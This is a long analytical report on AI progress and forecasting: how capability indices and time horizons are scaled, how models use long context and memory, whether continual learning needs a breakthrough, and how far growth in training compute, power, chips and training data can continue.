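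When the ECI launched, five points on the index roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, for example, the index rose by five points while the horizon went from one hour to two. The same models therefore form a fairly straight line when charted by ECI and an exponential curve when charted by time horizon, and the data don't establish either chart as the true one.

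In the ECI, the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch chose. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark scores just as well, but he considers the choice fairly harmless because the broad trend would remain with either curve. The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape is harder to defend, since it requires ability to translate into scores in the same way for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks.

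Measuring a model's ability by how long tasks take people can distort its progress. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing time horizon. By the figures that Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If the horizon were treated as ability itself, the 426-minute gain between these successive versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

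Lewis also explains the 2024 acceleration differently. Reasoning models arrived alongside many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models were good at. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they may have stretched the scale just as the new models reached it. METR's task set similarly joins very short software actions to longer tasks, and scores rise faster around the point where the two meet. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a join, shows no acceleration.

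This explanation fits the facts about as well as Epoch's, and WeirdML results can't distinguish them because both predict a straight line there. Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive. The new tests might really have steeper slopes, in which case the fitting handles them correctly. Refitting the ECI with only the older benchmarks wouldn't be decisive, because it would leave so little data that noise could hide a real acceleration. The Remote Labor Index can't settle the question either, because it began in October 2025.

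The reason to take the growth seriously is that several imperfect measures have risen together, and some use units that matter in their own right. An hour of human work, for example, means the same thing whatever curve Epoch fits, and an agent that delivers 41 acceptable projects out of 100 is more useful to a client than one that delivers two or three. Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad. Those are mixed so far. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, but effects on employment remain hard to detect.

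The measures agree much better when comparing models than when comparing tasks. Newer models have longer time horizons and also complete more paid projects. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer, so a project's length in human hours does not indicate whether an agent can do it. Scores rising together are therefore good evidence that something broad is improving, but weak evidence about the form the improvement takes.

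Forecasts of a particular event are less vulnerable to this problem than claims about exponential growth. Changing the scale of the vertical axis moves the curve and the threshold together, so it cannot change the date on which the curve crossed the threshold, but it can change an extrapolation. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 90% around March 2028. It would get there around September 2027 if the trend were extended in log-odds, which rise linearly with ability in the ECI's formula. The choice of scale therefore shifts this forecast by six months, and the difference grows as the trend is extended further.

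## Context, memory and learning during use

Most of the tests behind these trends start each task with a blank memory, so they provide little evidence about how AI uses context. "Context-aware" can mean three abilities: holding a long input at once, finding and combining the parts that matter, and retaining lessons for later tasks. For example, a new bookkeeper can spread a year of invoices across a desk, notice that two of them bill the same delivery, and know by March which supplier tends to double-bill. AI systems can now hold far more text than the bookkeeper and have become much better at finding and combining the relevant parts, but retaining lessons for later tasks is still their weak point.

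### Holding a long input

A model processes text as *tokens*, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Text outside the window doesn't affect the answer unless the model learned it in training.

Long windows require a lot of computation because of *attention*, the step in which a model scores how relevant each token is to the others. If each of n tokens is compared with all the earlier ones, there are about n²/2 pairs to score. A thousand tokens make half a million pairs and a million tokens make 500 billion, so an input 1,000 times as long needs a million times as many comparisons. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to n, so attention accounts for little of the total for a short question and most of it for a very long one.

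*Sliding-window attention* compares each token with only the nearest w tokens before it, which reduces the comparisons for an input of n tokens to about n × w. With a million tokens and a w of 1,000, that is 500 times fewer than full attention needs. Distant passages cannot connect directly this way, so designers keep some layers with full attention. Google's Gemma 4 mixes the two kinds, according to the primer *Gemma 4*. Computation in the full layers still grows with the square of the input length, which limits the saving. If one layer in six were full, attention on very long inputs would take about a sixth of the computation, but making the input ten times longer would still multiply that computation by nearly a hundred.

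Another method, FlashAttention, saves time and memory by moving less data around the chip. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically, although Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* credits FlashAttention with ending that growth. Providers also store a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, to avoid repeating the work. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for such text, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* price list.

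Context windows grew very fast for a while. Rickard's list runs from 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018 to 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 128,000 for a later version of GPT-4. In early 2024 Google's Gemini went from 32,000 to a million, according to Google's *What is a long context window?*, and it reached two million that May. Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023.

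The leading models have since stopped following that trend. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1.05 million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists one million for Anthropic's best model. According to AI Toolbox, the Gemini 4 models take just over a million. These windows are about half the size of the one Gemini offered in May 2024. If windows had kept growing thirtyfold a year since then, they would now hold about 10 billion tokens. Cost is probably part of the reason. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

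### Finding the parts that matter

A long window is of little use if the model loses track of what is in it. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model still reaches 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks:

| Model | Version released | Advertised window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
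| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

Llama 4 Scout had the longest window of any model in the data but could use less than a page of it at this standard. Google's *Long context* guide advertised "near-perfect retrieval" for Gemini 1.5. That claim is compatible with the 6,855 in the table if looking up a fact is much easier than the work in Epoch AI's benchmarks. The estimates are noisy. Two entries for what appears to be the same March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold. The improvement over nine months is too large for noise to explain, but the exact figures are unreliable.

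Longer inputs also tend to come with harder questions, which makes it difficult to tell which of the two causes a drop in scores. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, kept task difficulty constant and varied only input length. Across 18 models, performance became uneven as the input grew.

On at least one demanding test, that problem has nearly disappeared. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. For conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, OpenAI reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, up from 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The task still consists of finding a passage and copying it, and a model that excels at this could be mediocre at working out what forty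 documents jointly imply.

A more practical test is whether a longer window helps an agent with a long task. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has agents repeatedly play an obscure card-based board game. When the history gets too long, the software compresses it into a summary, a step called *compaction*. In August 2026, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the full window. Claude Fable 5 scored 12 percentage points higher with the longer history, but four other models did not benefit. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points lower, two Claude Opus models scored slightly lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same.

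### Retaining what an agent has learned

When a session ends, the model loses whatever was in its context window unless something carries it over. Compaction is the simplest way to keep a long job going, but it loses detail each time. OpenAI gives the example of losing the reason an earlier repair failed, which a programmer would want to remember. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, now lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed.

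The choice of memory software can greatly affect an agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two memory arrangements. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6%, at two-thirds of the cost, when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted longer histories. In the second arrangement, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is impressive learning during use, but the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the benchmark does not require an agent to improve over weeks.

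In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a board game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and getting really good can take dozens of playthroughs. The models tried few of the available card decks and kept taking avoidable damage. A strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, so poor note-taking does not fully explain the lack of improvement. A later guide with explicit steps helped more.

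By October the results had changed. Epoch AI measures learning by subtracting a model's score in a run of two playthroughs from its score in a run of ten. In one setting, this difference was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 and two to three for other leading models. According to an Epoch AI update, Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned it.

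Two findings temper this. Runs of 18 playthroughs, which Epoch AI dropped in September to save money, had added little over runs of ten. Generality Labs audited the benchmark in July and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors also thought the set-up held the agents back. Epoch AI largely agrees, but wants to measure whether models can organise their own notes without help.

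Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested memory on work-like tasks in six fields. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the labels change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The same system also answers each question with its memory wiped, and the benchmark compares the two:

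gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4% of the possible improvement over its score without memory by simply keeping the whole history in its context window. For example, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, gains 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most of any system. Agents often kept relying on early mistakes or outdated facts.

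Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1% and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves selected memories, gained 20.2%. The models tested are also old now. In late November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems, none of which used the models that improved at the board game.

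A developer could instead update the model's weights, the strengths of its connections, as it works. This is what many researchers mean by *continual learning*. Weights can absorb habits and skills that are hard to write down, without taking up space in the context window. The classic difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*. The same connections serve many purposes, so an adjustment that teaches the model one company's billing rules may damage unrelated knowledge or skills. Researchers have tested such methods on inserting new facts, or on learning a task from a prepared training set. Asawa and colleagues did not test any of these methods, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

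Separate weights for every customer would also complicate deployment. Epoch AI points out that a system that learns on the job, by whatever method, could acquire dangerous abilities after its developer has finished testing it.

### Whether learning on the job needs a breakthrough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their argument that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. On this view, a model with frozen weights lacks something essential, even if it has a good external memory. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas he and Javed have already developed.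 As founders, they have reason to be optimistic, and the claim needs to be demonstrated on a model as large as those companies now sell.

Epoch AI argues that much longer context windows might be enough for learning during use. A model can already learn from examples in its window, so a window that held months of work might substitute for experience. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, a million tokens cover about half an hour and 10 billion cover about eight months. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks through roughly 100,000 tokens a day, so a million tokens would hold ten days and a year would take about 36 million. One objection is that tacit knowledge is lost when it is written down. Epoch AI replies that models could spend idle time reworking their memories, or store them in a denser form than text.

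Progress since then has helped this side of the argument, though not in the way its supporters predicted. Context windows did not grow, and a window long enough for a year of text would need about 1,300 times as many comparisons under full attention as today's. Models instead got better at using notes, and within about three months this took them from no measurable learning at the board game to a clear gain. Frozen weights no longer look like a barrier to learning skills that take a person tens of hours. Nobody has shown the same for skills that take months, and the weak returns from longer runs are a reason for doubt.

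A test that settled this would have to rule out mere recall. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many benchmarks supply a history and then ask about it, which shows that a system can remember but not that it has formed a new ability. Better evidence would be that feedback improves a system's later behaviour relative to a matched system that never received it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies this idea to sequences of machine-learning research tasks. A decisive test would run for months in a real workplace, change some rules along the way, and compare frozen agents that keep notes, agents that update their weights, and newly hired people. If the frozen agents kept pace with the new hires, the argument that a breakthrough is needed would fail. If they levelled off after a few weeks while the others kept improving, Sutton and Javed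 would be largely right.

Whether memory tools suffice mainly affects the timing of the forecast. If they do, agents that learn a job over weeks could plausibly arrive within a few years, through routine gains that add up to a capability leap. The effect would be large, because accumulated experience could help agents close much of the gap that METR found between newcomers to its code and its maintainers.

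If a breakthrough is necessary, forecasters cannot predict its date by extrapolating trends. Time horizons might keep doubling while every agent still knew as little about its workplace as an employee in their first week. Regular retraining would help by bringing new public knowledge into the models fairly quickly. Astra's training data, for example, runs to the end of April 2026, only about four months before its release. But knowledge that exists only inside one hospital or engineering team would not reach the models as quickly, and jobs that depend on it could take much longer to automate than the benchmark trends suggest.

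## Computing power and how long its growth can last

Developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, which is easier to measure and project than the models' abilities. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth this fast can probably continue until about 2029, but not for fifty years, because the spending required would exceed world economic output in the 2030s.

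### What extra compute buys

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size and its training data. The usual form is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers train many small models and choose the constants E, A, B, a and b that best fit the results.

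Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a and b are both one third, which is close to the fitted values. Halving the second term then takes 8 times as many parameters, because the cube root of 8 is 2, and halving the third takes 8 times as much data. Doing both takes 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. If E is 1.8 and a developer starts at a loss of 2.4, equal steps down cost this much:

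| Loss | Amount above E | Compute relative to the start | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 times |
| 2.2 | 0.4 | 11 | 4 times |
| 2.1 | 0.3 | 64 | 6 times |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 729 | 11 times |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 46,656 | 64 times |

Each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying compute, and by a larger factor as the loss approaches E. With these exponents, increasing compute fourfold each year cuts the remaining avoidable loss by about a fifth annually. Developers therefore need exponential growth in compute to keep reducing this loss at a steady proportional rate, unless better methods lower A and B.

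The formula comes from two papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) showed that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, and recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gave the law its present form. It found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and later work has mostly supported this finding.

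In 2024 a team from Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data and corrected the constants, raising b from 0.28 to 0.37, which makes extra data more valuable than the original paper implied. Developers have also moved away from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, and developers often use much higher ratios because smaller models cost less to run.

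The law covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or inference compute, which also improve results. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that reasoning models also keep improving with more reinforcement-learning compute.

### Money, better chips and longer runs

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much performance each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts.

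| Component | Longer-term growth per year | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chip cluster | 1.9 times | All compute spending: 3 times at OpenAI, 4 times at Anthropic |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.49 times since 2023 |
| Length of run | 1.2 times | Steady at about two months |

The longer-term rates multiply to about 3 times a year, less than the measured growth of 4 to 5 times. Lower-precision arithmetic probably explains part of the difference, since Nvidia's H100 chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The estimates also cover different models and periods, so an exact match was unlikely. Epoch AI often quotes growth of 2.5 times a year in the cost of a training run, but that cost already includes chip time, so multiplying it by the growth in run length would count run length twice.

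Spending is the largest component of growth in computing power. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how much spending on a single training run has grown.

Chip performance per dollar has improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that it barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average of 49% a year therefore depends heavily on one product cycle, and its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%. But the growth rate over a longer period is also about 49% a year, based on Nvidia's GB300 delivering about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets,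 and gains on real workloads can be quite different.

Longer training runs can add little more to the growth in compute. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who trains for too long will be overtaken by one who starts later with better tools. Extending a two-month run to a full year would multiply its compute by six, but a developer could do that only once.

### Two studies of what is feasible by 2030

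In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. The answer was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which would keep growth at four times a year. Data had a very wide range of its own. The other limits were:

| Limit | What would be available by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
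|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Power was the tightest limit. The Llama run needed 27 megawatts (MW) for 16,000 H100s and their supporting equipment, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 GW.

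The time needed to supply more electricity is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Epoch AI calculated that building and running the necessary power stations would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. But a US transmission line typically takes ten years to complete, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that two specialised steps still limited AI chip production in 2025: making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and *advanced packaging*, which joins that memory to the processor. The four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of each, by value, but only 12% of its advanced processor production. Manufacturers can therefore make many more AI chips by expanding memory and packaging before processor supply becomes the limit.

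Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model's layers and between chips. A model must update its parameters on one batch of tokens before starting the next, so the time each update takes limits how quickly a run can finish. Even distant data centres could work together under this limit. If an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connected them, each update would need about 110 milliseconds of signalling, allowing 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

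Epoch AI's 2025 study, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended current trends instead of estimating limits. It projected training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters costing around $200 billion and drawing about 10 GW. That is half the compute of the 2024 estimate but more power, mainly because the 2024 estimate assumed that runs would triple in length, whereas by 2025 they had settled at about two months. Without the tripling, the 2024 calculation gives 17 GW for 2 × 10^29 FLOP and about 8 GW for 10^29. On this evidence, the later projection is more realistic.

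### How the forecasts look in December 2026

The supply of AI computing power is growing at a rate within the range the 2024 study assumed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The study assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and their speed by 44%, which implies growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs in the sales data aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

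By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year measured. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s in the autumn of 2027, roughly the 2024 study's estimate of what the world would need for one developer to train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Two-month runs might require three times as many, but capacity would still reach that level around the end of 2028.

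Individual data centres are also growing quickly, though planned sites suggest slower growth ahead. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW. New Carlisle has already reached the bottom of the 2024 study's range for a single campus in 2030. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

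The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and the largest site expected by January 2028 is expected to have 3.7 million, which would mean doubling every ten months. Developers may announce a larger site, but one that opens in early 2028 would usually have to be under construction already.

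A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in a two-month training run, assuming it uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed. This is ten times Grok 4's training compute and in line with the long-term trend. The same calculation gives 1.5 × 10^28 for the largest site of January 2028. Reaching 10^29 by 2030 would take nearly seven times as much compute, so developers will probably have to link several sites.

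Capacity to run agents has grown faster than capacity to train models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that inference capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A chip that generates text must repeatedly read the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, so its arithmetic units are often idle. The index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Inference capacity may matter more than raw computing power for agentic AI, since a long task can use a great deal of inference compute.

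Even so, supply hasn't kept up with demand. In May, Epoch AI warned that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents working with long inputs. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026. Better chips don't make AI cheaper for users while developers are bidding against one another for every chip available.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the 2025 study assumed, which was a tripling each year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This weakens the common objection that nobody will pay for such large clusters. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion, so reaching the $200 billion cluster projected for 2030 requires cluster cost to grow only about 1.5 times a year.

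Financing the whole industry is harder. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth depends on lenders and outside investors, who can change their minds quickly.

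Local opposition has become a more serious obstacle than either study expected. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Companies can move to places with less opposition. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. Opposition is therefore more likely to delay construction than to stop it, but delay matters a great deal if the power for one training run has to grow roughly tenfold in four years.

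### Why growth should slow around 2029

Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown, and they can do that only until they are using most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose their share was 20%, their compute quadruples each year, and the world total grows 2.6-fold each year. Their share then rises by a factor of 1.54 each year and reaches 100% in about 3.7 years, in the second half of 2029.

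Projecting the growth of training runs gives nearly the same date. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, and the 2024 study estimated that one developer might devote at most 26% of that compute to a run. If the compute used in leading runs grows 4.5-fold a year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, runs will reach that ceiling in a little over four years.

From then on, the largest runs can grow only as fast as total capacity. To keep total capacity growing fourfold each year with chips that improve by 49% a year, the world would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach about $7 trillion after two years and $20 trillion after three. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI had already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

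Such an acceleration is conceivable because employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, and investors would have good reason to spend trillions on systems that could do much of that work. The 2025 study cites a simplified economic model in which the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. But the returns would have to appear by about 2029 to prevent a slowdown, and power stations and chip factories would still take years to build.

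Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. If annual spending stayed flat, each year's chips would still provide 49% more computing power per dollar than the last, and older chips would remain in use. Total compute would eventually double about every 20 months, compared with every six months if it quadrupled every year.

### The arithmetic of fifty years

If training compute grew fourfold every year for fifty years, it would increase by a factor of 4^50, or about 10^30. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest training run of the mid-2070s would use about 6 × 10^56 FLOP.

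Funding is the first limit on the growth of computing power. If AI spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and doubles every year while the world economy grows by 3% a year, it passes a tenth of world output in about 2030 and all of it in 2033. If spending instead grows by 70% a year, as it recently has at large cloud companies, it passes world output in about 2036. Faster economic growth would not delay the limit for long. Even if AI raised world growth to 30% a year, spending that doubled annually would overtake output in about 2037, about four years later than with 3% growth.

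Better chips could keep going much longer. An improvement of 1.4 times a year in performance per dollar, sustained for forty years, comes to about 700,000-fold. The result is very sensitive to the rate, since 1.3 times a year gives 36,000-fold and 1.49 gives more than 8 million-fold. A generous budget for the largest training run of 2076 might look like this:

| Source of growth | Assumption | Factor |
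|---|---|---|
| AI's share of world output | Rises from 1% to 10% | 10 |
| World output | Grows 3% a year for fifty years | 4.4 |
| Share of AI compute in one run | Rises from 2.5% to 25% | 10 |
| Length of run | Rises from two months to a year | 6 |
| Performance per dollar | Grows 1.4 times a year for forty years, then stops | 700,000 |
| **Total** | | **About 2 billion** |

On these assumptions, fifty years of economic growth and chip improvement would yield a two-billion-fold increase, which developers would reach in about 15 years if today's fourfold growth a year continued. The simple extrapolation is 10^21 times larger.

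Even this budget assumes too much about energy. The price of chips per operation has fallen faster than their energy use per operation, so each dollar of hardware uses more and more power. Energy efficiency has improved by about 28% a year. The 2025 study cites an analysis by Ho and colleagues (2023) suggesting that conventional chips can become at least another 50 times more efficient. A 50-fold gain would take until about 2040 at that rate.

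If performance per dollar rose 700,000-fold but energy efficiency stopped improving after a 50-fold gain, each dollar's worth of chips would need 14,000 times as much power as today. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1,700 watts with its supporting equipment, or about 0.06 watts per dollar, so the future hardware would need nearly 800 watts per dollar. At the 2024 study's data-centre electricity price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of chips would use about $600 of electricity a year. Electricity would then make up nearly all of the total cost, which could fall little further unless electricity became much cheaper or chips became more efficient.

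The total supply of electricity sets another ceiling. The world uses about 23,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 × 10^19 joules. An H100 with its supporting equipment uses about 8.5 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation. On hardware 50 times as efficient, a single run using all of the world's electricity for a year could perform about 5 × 10^33 operations. This is 10 million times Grok 4's compute, and fourfold annual growth would reach it around 2037. The budget of 2 billion times Grok 4's compute would need nearly 200 times as much electricity as the world now produces in a year, even on this more efficient hardware.

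### Room for new hardware

The estimate of a 50-fold improvement applies to chips of the present kind, and physics allows much more. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. If one 8-bit operation erases about a thousand bits inside the processor, its minimum energy is about 3 × 10^-18 joules, some 300,000 times less than an H100 system uses per operation. The thousand-bit figure is a rough guess, and a different circuit design could change it considerably.

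Several technologies might close part of the gap. Chips that compute inside their own memory would spend less energy moving data, and optical or superconducting circuits could reduce losses in wires. *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's limit, although it would have to run slowly to save energy. Nobody has built an AI system of useful size that way. Fifty years of research could well produce one of these technologies, so a forecast that treats the 50-fold figure as final is too pessimistic about the second half of the period.

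New hardware would do little to prolong fourfold annual growth, however. A tenfold gain in efficiency or electricity supply would extend it by only 20 months. Even if hardware reached the rough Landauer limit, a run using all of today's electricity would fall short of the trend in about 2043. By the mid-2070s, the trend would require over 100,000 times more operations than such hardware could perform in a year using the Sun's entire energy output.

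## Training data and the supply of feedback

Larger training runs need more text. At the scaling law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C operations needs about √(20C/6) tokens, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, while the amount of text on the web probably grows by less than 10%.

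### How much human text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human writing and when training runs would use all of it. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text was good enough to use, and that training on the usable part several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

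In 2024 the largest known datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4 times a year. The forecast was that training runs would reach the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter:

| Tokens per parameter | Stock fully used by |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 2025 |

A 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The prediction was wrong because carefully filtered web pages trained models better than books and papers did, and because text could be repeated in training without much harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends on filtering and training methods as well as on how much people write.

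Compute has since grown enough that the limit should start to matter. The largest data centre of July 2026 could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in two months. At 100 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would need about 290 trillion tokens, almost the entire effective stock. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't check how close they are to the limit.

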